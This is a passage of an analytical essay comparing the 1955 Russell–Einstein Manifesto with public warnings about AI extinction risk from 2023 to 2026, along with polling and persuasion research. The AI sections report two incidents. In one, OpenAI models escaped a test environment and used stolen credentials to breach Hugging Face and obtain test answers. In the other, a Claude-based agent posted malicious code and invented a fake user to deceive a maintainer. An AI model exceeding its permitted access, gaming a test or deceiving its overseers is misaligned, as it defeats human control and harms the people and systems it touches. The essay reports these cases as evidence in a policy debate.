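Wittner makes a bolder claim, that the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, "clearly drew" his slogan of "new thinking" from the manifesto's line about learning to think in a new way. The phrase alone is weak evidence, since other Soviet officials had used it before Gorbachev. When Lenz passed on the same suggestion, the Russell archivist Kenneth Blackwell would say only that it was possible. Testimony from Gorbachev's circle is better evidence. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, recalled that the manifesto had offered politicians "the key" to the hardest riddles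 of the age, and his adviser Georgi Arbatov traced major ideas of the new thinking to Einstein and Russell. Both men had little to gain by crediting foreigners, even though politicians like to link their policies to distinguished thinkers.

Some of Wittner's other examples came after the manifesto or alongside it, but were not clearly caused by it. He lists the Mainau Declaration among the signatories' contributions to the campaign that followed, although Born and Hahn had planned it before Russell's press conference. He also says the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov began his campaign against the arms race in response to the manifesto. In November 1955 Sakharov attended the test in Kazakhstan of a hydrogen bomb he had helped to design. Its effects disturbed him, and he began to criticize testing publicly a few years later.

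### Russell's disappointment

Russell did not think Pugwash had worked. He chaired its committee for several years, but in a 1961 speech he said the scientists "might just as well have stayed quietly at home", because the world respected them only as "merchants of death". He had put his hopes in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British movement founded in 1958, and believed that only mass protest would make governments listen. He resigned from Pugwash in 1967. In his *Autobiography* he is unenthusiastic about Pugwash and suggests that its main benefit was social, since it let scientists from different countries meet.

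Lenz points out that Russell judged success partly by publicity. Pugwash was bound to disappoint him by that standard, because its members had decided to work in private. His speech also came two years before the 1963 test ban, but he did not change his mind afterwards. A sceptic can still make the case against the manifesto without mentioning publicity.

The manifesto's signatories had asked governments to recognize that war no longer served their purposes, but governments kept preparing for it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb of more than a megaton four months after the press conference, and Britain tested its first in 1957. That July, the scientists at Pugwash acknowledged in Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting* that in the two years since the manifesto, stockpiles had grown and more countries were making nuclear weapons or trying to. France tested its first nuclear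 bomb in 1960 and China in 1964.

Nobody knows how fast governments would have armed without the manifesto, so it may have had some effect. But any restraint it produced was small compared with the build-up. The United States had about 2,400 nuclear warheads in 1955 and about 31,000 in 1967, when Russell left Pugwash.

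## Statements that AI could cause human extinction, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, many researchers who build artificial intelligence have warned that it could wipe out humanity. They worry mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, because they don't know how people would control it. Four public warnings have attracted the most attention: a one-sentence statement in May 2023, a call for a ban in October 2025, an open letter by company employees in July 2026, and a burst of personal statements that September.

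The best-known of these researchers is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist. His work since the 1980s on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, laid the foundations of today's AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Journalists call him the "godfather of AI", and he has a better claim to that title than Einstein had to "father of the bomb", because Hinton did the research himself.

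### Hinton's regret

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The *New York Times*, in a passage reproduced in The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, reported that a part of him now regretted his life's work. This is the reporter's summary, just as "one great mistake" comes from Pauling's summary of what Einstein told him. Hinton's quoted words are less emotional. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

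In Stockholm for the Nobel ceremony, Geoffrey Hinton said, "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," but wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). A year later, he told the journalist Jany Hejuan Zhao that there are two kinds of regret, and that he had no "guilty regret," which he defined as regret for something you knew was wrong when you did it (Sun, 2025). "I wasn't very aware of the risks, and so I don't feel guilty," he said.

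By November 2026 he sounded gloomier. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. The headline of TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'* quotes him as saying that perhaps we would have been "better off never developing it". This is regret in Bernard Williams's most basic sense, but not an admission of wrongdoing.

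Like Einstein in most of his remarks, Hinton wishes things had turned out differently but stands by what he did, given what he knew at the time. Einstein acted out of fear of a German bomb, which he later learned was unfounded, while Hinton acted out of a hope he later came to doubt. Einstein also said that he saw the danger to mankind when he signed the letter, whereas Hinton says he did not see the danger when he did his work.

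Hinton's definition of guilty regret leaves out people who did not know they were doing harm but should have. Warnings were available. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, mentions that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and that Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade. People also used to ask Hinton why he worked on a technology that could be dangerous, and according to The Week he would answer by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about going ahead with something "technically sweet". But they may have been asking about weapons or jobs, and he expected superintelligence to take much longer, so any carelessness on his part was slight.

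If someone else would have done the same work a few years later, Hinton still made it happen sooner, which weakens the "normal excuse". He worries about the timing, and said in Stockholm that "we're going to get superintelligence faster than I thought". The case against Einstein's letter also depended on whether it sped up the building of the bomb.

### One sentence, May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, among the signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei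 of Anthropic. Some professors at Chinese universities signed too, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

The signatories made no specific demand. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to make the subject respectable. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope of bringing the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. It explained that people found it hard to talk about the most severe risks.

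Reporters added emotion that the sentence lacked. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, quoted it and added, "Yikes." Vincent's article for the Australian broadcaster ABC, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, described the creators of AI as "screaming in unison". The center had encouraged this with a press release announcing that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had said only that it deserved similar priority. Russell's press release in 1955 was likewise blunter than the manifesto.

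### A call for prohibition, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a much more demanding text on 22 October 2025. The 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. Extinction appears only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns, after unemployment, lost freedoms and national security.

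AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. None of the signatories it highlights heads a leading AI company.

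The Future of Life Institute collected coverage from outlets ranging from Fox News to the *Guardian*. Famous people with no expertise in AI helped to attract it. Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), names the prince before Hinton, a Nobel laureate.

Support was similarly broad in 2026 for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a statement in favour of keeping people in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

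### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

The next statement came from inside the companies. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI paused its own model training.

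A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the full text, which is about 160 words long. The employees wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. They saw "a real risk" that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction.

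The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. An early count quoted by Mowshowitz found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories' seniority was therefore more impressive than their number, though many employees may not have seen the letter on its first day.

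The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories wanted different things, and their comments support this. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who also signed looked forward to a "pantheon of artificial superintelligences".

Outsiders mostly read the letter as a sign of alarm. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said it almost seemed like "a call for help", though he told Nolan that the signatories he knew did not want a pause. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". The letter opens with the hope that AI could create a much better future, an outcome that is "not guaranteed". Soares replied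 that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would start by praising the commute. Mowshowitz shared some of Soares's impatience but thought blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

Hydrogen bombs had a similar history. Russell gave his radio talk nine months after the Bravo test. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the sponsors of three state AI laws, called the summer's incidents "a warning shot". But Bravo was much stronger evidence of the danger, because it let scientists measure how far deadly fallout could spread. The Hugging Face breach showed that models would break rules to reach a goal, but not that they could kill anyone.

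### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered their safety work inadequate given the pressure of competition, but did not accuse either company of faking it. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own to build such a technology.

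Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI could kill everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was doing its best but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Some reports confused the two men. Veiga refers to "two former Anthropic safety researchers" and credits Coxon with the 10 per cent estimate. But Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and Hubinger still worked for Anthropic. The number closely matches Hubinger's post, so Veiga probably attributed it to the wrong man. The mistake matters because a departing employee might exaggerate, while Hubinger was describing the state of his own work in a way that could embarrass his employer.

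Two more senior researchers backed them within days. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, who devised a standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*.

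*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as giving a 10 per cent chance of human extinction over twenty years and, in April 2024, as putting the existential threat above 50 per cent. These numbers are informal guesses. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Veiga cites, found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control. It described the likelihood and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

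Christiano became more specific in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he thought the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. People might survive a takeover, so this was not a forecast of extinction. He also wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because thieves could too easily steal the results.

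In Toronto, he supported his warning with a recent safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field retells it, an agent built on Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second, fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton explains how such behaviour might become deadly. An AI given one goal may adopt others as steps towards it, and one of those might be to get rid of people. The test supports the first part of this argument, that AI will deceive people who stand in its way, but provides no evidence on whether an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

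### How much to trust the insiders

The best argument for taking these warnings seriously is that the people giving them know the technology and have reasons to keep quiet. Coxon gave up his career in AI. Hubinger publicly admitted that his team had no solution to its central problem. Tyler Johnston, whose organisation watches the AI industry, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning in itself.

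In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) replies that the industry has imposed the story of deadly AI on the public. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that calling AI dangerous flatters them as much as calling it useful. He criticises journalists for assuming that the people who make a technology know best what it will do to the world. He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news creates experts.

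Ball's argument is strongest against the companies and their leaders. A chief executive who says his product might end the world is also saying how powerful it is, and new rules may burden his smaller competitors more than him. Such a warning can serve his interests and still be true. The argument is weaker against Hinton, who had left Google before he gave his warnings, and against Ball's own examples of earlier alarm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

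His point about expertise is harder to answer. A researcher can know how to train a model without knowing how governments, companies and the public will react to it. The manifesto's signatories had the same weakness when they predicted what governments would do.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object on different grounds in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. People and institutions need time to adopt a technology, which gives them time to adapt to it. The three writers call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

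The Hugging Face breach partly supports and partly weakens the argument made by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. The models caused trouble without any institution adopting them first. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's tests, which is the kind of resilience the three want. Their argument is convincing for jobs and the economy, where AI usually needs somebody's permission to act, but less so for an AI that escapes control and would be acting without permission.

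### The political response in autumn 2026

Amodei responded to Coxon and Hubinger on 12 September by calling for the industry to slow down. According to Veiga, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026).

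On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" ("Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'", Associated Press, September 2026). He later set up a task force on superintelligence. By early November he was saying, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China ("Trump says AI risks can be managed", Reuters, November 2026).

Trump changed his tone more than his policy. Veiga's report shows that he had already acknowledged the need for some regulation on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" remark. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's "Trump warns against robust regulations" (November 2026). In 1955 a British minister accepted that nuclear war would be terrible but ignored the manifesto's remedy, whereas Trump denied the danger and then accepted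 a mild remedy for it.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies made an illegal agreement among competitors when their leaders supported a slowdown ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, September 2026). Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the July signatories, had already named antitrust law as an obstacle. Whatever its legal merits, the suit illustrates why the employees wanted a government to organise any slowdown. Russell's signatories had no customers who could bring such a complaint.

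In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. According to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The precursor provision could cover products already in use, which is the objection in Reason's headline, but without it the ban might not apply to any system until it was too late.

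Amodei took a narrower approach in November, proposing outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Ball, who has a very different view of the industry, had been suspicious of its motives for similar reasons.

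Hinton briefed senators on 16 September, and in an October interview he proposed that companies prove their models safe before release, as drug makers must, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. That month he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026).

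Hinton did less than Russell to keep the cause above politics. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* (2026) takes its headline from one of his interviews. Russell also had strong opinions about politicians, but in the manifesto he promised to say nothing that would appeal to one side more than the other. Hinton was speaking for himself and had made no such promise, but if the aim was to persuade Trump to regulate AI, the insult was unlikely to help.

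### The statements beside the manifesto

| | Manifesto, July 1955 | Sentence, May 2023 | Call for a ban, October 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Warnings of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A little over 1,000 words | 22 words | 30 words and a preamble | About 160 words | Posts and interviews |
| Hedging | War "might quite possibly" end the human race | "Risk", with no probability | "Potential" extinction, in the preamble only | "Could", "may", "a real risk" | Hubinger: more than 10% in a decade |
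| Mechanism | Fallout from hydrogen bombs | None | None in the statement itself | Automated AI research outruns human control | Self-improving AI that nobody can align |
| Remedy | Governments give up war | None beyond "a global priority" | A ban until experts and the public are satisfied | Tools for a later slowdown | No shared remedy; Amodei called for a slowdown |
| Signatories' stake | None was building bombs | Many ran or worked for AI companies | Mostly outsiders | All worked for AI companies | One had just resigned; one still worked at Anthropic |
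| Political balance | Communists and non-Communists, but no Soviet citizen | Company heads and academics, some from China | American left and right | Rival companies; a request to Washington only | Individuals speaking for themselves |
| Press | Front pages; some mockery | Wide and alarmed | Wide, with celebrities prominent | Struck by the rivals' agreement | Intense, with some scepticism |
| Governments | Britain "noted" it; arms build-up continued | Discussion at summits | No ban; a bill in Congress a year later | State lawmakers called for more protection | Trump: "hoax", then guardrails |

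### Building what they warn of

The manifesto's signatories could not start or stop a nuclear war. Rotblat had worked on the atomic bomb but left the Manhattan Project before the war ended. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 sentence while their companies were competing to build more powerful AI, and all the July signatories worked for AI companies. Even Christiano, whom Field calls "formerly of OpenAI", had recently joined its board, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), though he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

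The warnings can still be sincere. Coxon explained that researchers can see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, which is almost the reasoning of the 1939 letter. The heads of the AI companies are in effect signing both the letter and the manifesto, because they race for fear of a rival while warning everyone about the race.

Einstein's experience is a reason to examine that fear. AI companies can check it more easily than he could because they can study one another's products, though not all of their rivals' private work. If they cite a competitor as the reason for not slowing down, they should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. The July signatories' request for shared tools makes sense because a trustworthy way to verify that rivals had slowed down would remove much of the excuse for racing.

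The company leaders' warnings also differ from the dread of people who have no control over the danger. The leaders are racing one another towards it while each asks governments to slow everyone down. They may be right that slowing down alone would achieve little, but they have a choice that bystanders lack. According to Constantin, Christiano told Patel's listeners that if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a pause, it would probably happen.

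The 1957 promise by eighteen West German physicists to stay out of nuclear weapons work went further than any of the AI statements. Coxon's resignation is the nearest equivalent. The physicists gave up less than an AI researcher would by making such a promise, since West Germany had no bomb programme for them to leave, but nobody could doubt that they meant what they said. The July signatories would give up nothing until a government acted on their request, so it is weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's resignation.

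### Without imagery or remedy

The 2023 sentence has none of the manifesto's imagery, such as agonizing deaths or a new Paradise. It mentions extinction and pandemics in the same even tone, and doesn't explain how AI might kill people or what anyone should do about it.

Hendrycks gave up these things to win signatures. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported it, but that Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the May sentence, which called for no restrictions. The October 2025 statement again proposed a remedy, and its organisers could no longer list the same company heads as signatories.

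Bertrand Russell, in contrast, kept the eloquence that had put off Lord Adrian and the remedy that troubled Joliot-Curie. He got eleven signatures and a text that people still quote. Few are likely to quote the 2023 sentence for its style, and even Veiga, writing for the Associated Press, dropped five of its words, by accident or for brevity. But that short sentence got the heads of three competing companies to admit publicly that their products might lead to extinction, and critics have held them to that admission ever since.

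After the Bravo test, Russell could also name a cause of death that readers had seen in the news, whereas researchers who feared AI in 2023 disagreed about what it would do. Hendrycks listed possibilities for reporters, including new biological weapons, but if he had named one in the statement, signatories who feared something else might have refused to sign.

Leaving out the remedy did more harm than leaving out the imagery. A government could welcome the 2023 sentence, hold a summit and truthfully say that it had made the risk a priority. British ministers could not adopt the manifesto as easily, which is perhaps why they only "noted" it. The omission was reasonable in a first statement meant to get people talking. By July 2026, companies were reporting that their models had broken into other firms' systems. More than a thousand experts could still agree only to ask for the means of slowing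 down, and their failure to agree on when to use them was a more serious fault than the omission in 2023.

### Who has compared AI with the bomb

People who warn about AI usually compare it with the Manhattan Project or the Cold War, and seldom mention the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. On the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement in 2023, it quoted Oppenheimer's remark that "we knew the world would not be the same". Hendrycks, who wanted people to act while there was still time, called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before the atomic bomb existed. Three years later Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the July letter, compared AI that improves itself to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and some of Nolan's experts recommended a treaty modelled on nuclear arms control. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026)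 used the Cold War comparison to reassure readers, suggesting that the AI problem may be easier to fix than the Cold War was.

Hendrycks's precedent is awkward because the scientists' most consequential conversation before the bomb led to the 1939 letter, in which Einstein asked for faster research. Most of their public warnings came after Hiroshima.

Hendrycks also said that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war", and that AI needed the same effort. There has been no nuclear war, and governments limited testing, but the American stockpile grew more than tenfold in the twelve years after the manifesto. If governments responded to warnings about AI as they did to Russell's, they would first expand AI greatly.

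## Whether fame and alarm change minds

The standing of the manifesto's signatories, above all Einstein, and its frightening claim about the future might both have persuaded people. Readers encountered both at once, so we can't tell from its reception which mattered more. To separate them, an experimenter would show the same alarming text to two groups, with Einstein's name on one group's copies and an unknown name on the other's, then repeat the test with a calmer text. No such experiment exists for 1955, but pollsters questioned the public about the hydrogen bomb before and after July of that year, and psychologists have separately tested how the speaker and fear affect persuasion.

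### What Americans already believed

Most Americans already thought nuclear weapons were terrible before Russell wrote the manifesto. Sylvia Eberhart, writing in 1947 about surveys from the year before, reported that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb and that nearly all stressed its destructiveness. Many expected it to be used again. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than fifty studies and found that in polls since 1946, between 63 and 79 per cent of Americans thought any new major war would be nuclear. Most of the public therefore already accepted the manifesto's first premise.

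Most people polled in the 1950s probably did not expect a nuclear war to bring universal death. In 1951 Gallup asked people how safe they would feel in their own community in an "atomic war", and 42 per cent said safe while half said unsafe. According to Fiske, only about 40 per cent in the 1950s rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Early in the decade, 68 per cent thought the military would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. These polls did not measure whether people thought mankind could die out. But anyone sure that a war would kill everybody would have had to rate their own chances as poor, so hardly more than 40 per cent can have held that view, and probably far fewer did.

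The public also knew little about fallout, the cause of death that the signatories had in mind. In *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis based on more than 500 opinion surveys, Graham (1989) reports that only 17 per cent of Americans could explain fallout in March 1955. By late 1961, 56 per cent could, the largest gain in knowledge he found on any nuclear issue. The manifesto may have helped a little, but so did six years of bomb tests, congressional hearings and newspaper stories.

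### Before and after July 1955

In March 1955, four months before the manifesto, the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans whether the country "should continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or should we stop them now", and 80 per cent supported continuing. When it repeated the question in February 1956, seven months after the manifesto, 83 per cent did. Graham's surveys averaged about 1,500 respondents, and with samples of that size a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

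The two surveys show no visible swing against testing, but they provide little evidence about the manifesto's effect. The Geneva summit and the first Soviet test of more than a megaton also took place between them. The signatories had asked governments to give up war, not tests, so a reader whom Russell had completely convinced could have given either answer. No American or British poll from the period isolates the manifesto's effect.

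The March survey shows how much the answer depends on the question. Only 15 per cent wanted the United States to stop its tests. The interviewers then asked the 80 per cent who wanted to continue about a treaty in which every country, including the Soviet Union, gave up such tests, and 62 per cent of them, or half of the whole sample, called it a good idea. Graham adds the 15 per cent who wanted to stop anyway and concludes that 65 per cent would have supported a joint halt. Those who wanted to continue but favoured the treaty were objecting to the United States stopping alone.

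Answers about banning the bomb followed the same pattern. In October 1947, 40 per cent favoured international control of atomic energy if "we" had to destroy the bombs on hand. In October 1949, when the wording was "we, and all other countries", 57 per cent did. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in the meantime, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

The poll closest to the manifesto is British. In October 1955 Gallup asked 1,000 adults whether they would approve of using the hydrogen bomb in three situations. MORI's *Attitudes To Nuclear Weapons* reprints the results:

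| Use of the hydrogen bomb against an enemy that | Approve | Disapprove | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not have it | 11% | 77% | 12% |
| has it but is not using it | 22% | 64% | 14% |
| has it and uses it against us | 76% | 16% | 8% |

Three months after the press conference at Caxton Hall, most British people rejected using the bomb first, but three-quarters would have used it in retaliation. That is much closer to Churchill's view than to Russell's. A person could agree with every warning in the manifesto and still support retaliation, because someone who believes in deterrence wants the enemy to expect it.

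In May 1954, 24 per cent of the British agreed that "we should not use atomic weapons in any circumstance", according to Peace News' *At least a fifth of the British population has always been unilateralist*. The 16 per cent who disapproved of retaliation in October 1955 are not evidence that opposition had fallen, because Gallup's October question described an enemy already attacking with hydrogen bombs, which would make almost anyone more willing to retaliate. In April 1960, two years after the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began, 20 per cent wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons entirely, and in May 1963, 23 per cent did. Peace News collected these polls to show that the cause has always had solid support, but they also suggest that some of the busiest years of protest added very little to that support.

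### Polls on AI

In April 2023, weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In the summer of 2025, the figure was 43 per cent. Two years of warnings from the best-known researchers in the field had apparently not raised it, though the first poll was taken at an already anxious time, days after the open letter calling for a six-month pause had been in the news.

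More people want AI developed cautiously than fear it will cause extinction. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 Americans shortly before it called for a prohibition that October. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

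The institute was campaigning for almost exactly that condition, and its figure combines people who want superintelligence once it is safe with people who never want it. Few respondents are likely to object to requiring safety if they aren't told about any drawbacks. In 2005, MORI tested how mentioning the cost affected support for replacing Britain's Trident nuclear weapons. Support was 44 per cent in the half of its British sample that wasn't told the cost, and 33 per cent in the half told it would be about £25 billion, or roughly 1,000 new schools. Support for requiring safety might fall as much if a question about superintelligence mentioned delayed medicines or China carrying on alone.

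All of these AI polls came before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the warnings that September, so they cannot show whether either changed anyone's mind.

### The name on the page

In a well-known experiment from the manifesto's period, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested how a speaker's standing affects persuasion (*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, 1951). They gave Yale students articles on four subjects, varying only the named source. One article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine, named either J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. Over all four subjects, a net 23 per cent of students moved towards the article's view if they thought the source trustworthy, and 7 per cent if they did not. For the submarine article, the figures were 36 per cent and zero.

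Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students who had read a trusted source had drifted back towards their earlier opinions, while those who had read a distrusted one had moved towards its view, presumably because they remembered the argument better than its source. If the manifesto worked the same way, Einstein's name would have helped most in the first few days, and after that the manifesto's influence would have depended on its text.

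Sixty-one students are a small sample for that conclusion. Hovland and Weiss also had no unknown source for comparison, so the gap may be due more to distrust of *Pravda* than to respect for Oppenheimer. This matters for the manifesto because Einstein signed it alongside Joliot-Curie, a Communist. The experiment also didn't separate fame from expertise. Oppenheimer was an authority on atomic energy, whereas Einstein had no special knowledge of fallout. Among those who have warned about superintelligence, Geoffrey Hinton has relevant expertise, as Oppenheimer did, while Prince Harry is famous but not an expert.

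Graham doubts that prominent people change public opinion much. In his data, public attitudes changed in response to events, and he found no sign of beliefs spreading from experts and politicians to the public. One of his examples is Truman's decision in early 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. The share of Americans who wanted to try again for an agreement with Russia rose from 49 per cent before the announcement to 69 per cent after it. Among college graduates, it rose from 50 to 79 per cent.

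The example is weaker than it looks. Gallup first asked about seeking an agreement "before we try to make a Hydrogen bomb", which implied a delay, and then about controlling both kinds of bomb, which did not. Einstein also warned on television that February about the end of all life. The event, the new wording and perhaps Einstein's warning could each account for part of the rise.

A prominent speaker can also divide people. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. Opinion on testing had not followed party lines before, but according to Graham it split sharply along them during the campaign and for six months after the vote. The risk of such a split gave the Future of Life Institute a good reason to want both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on its list.

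### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of people who saw the frightening message scored above the midpoint of those who did not, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the message had no effect. The effect is modest but dependable, and the paper found no evidence that frightening people generally backfires.

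Fear appeals had about twice the effect when the message also told people that they could do something and that it would work (0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 without such a statement). This comparison calls for some caution because it is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways too. Fear appeals also worked better for things people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits they have to keep up.

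By this standard the manifesto was a poor appeal to the general public, because only governments could meet its demands, such as renouncing war. Only the proposal for a conference gave anyone outside government something to do, and it was meant for scientists. Scientists did meet at Pugwash, at Cyrus Eaton's expense, which fits the finding about practical advice fairly well, though one case can't confirm it.

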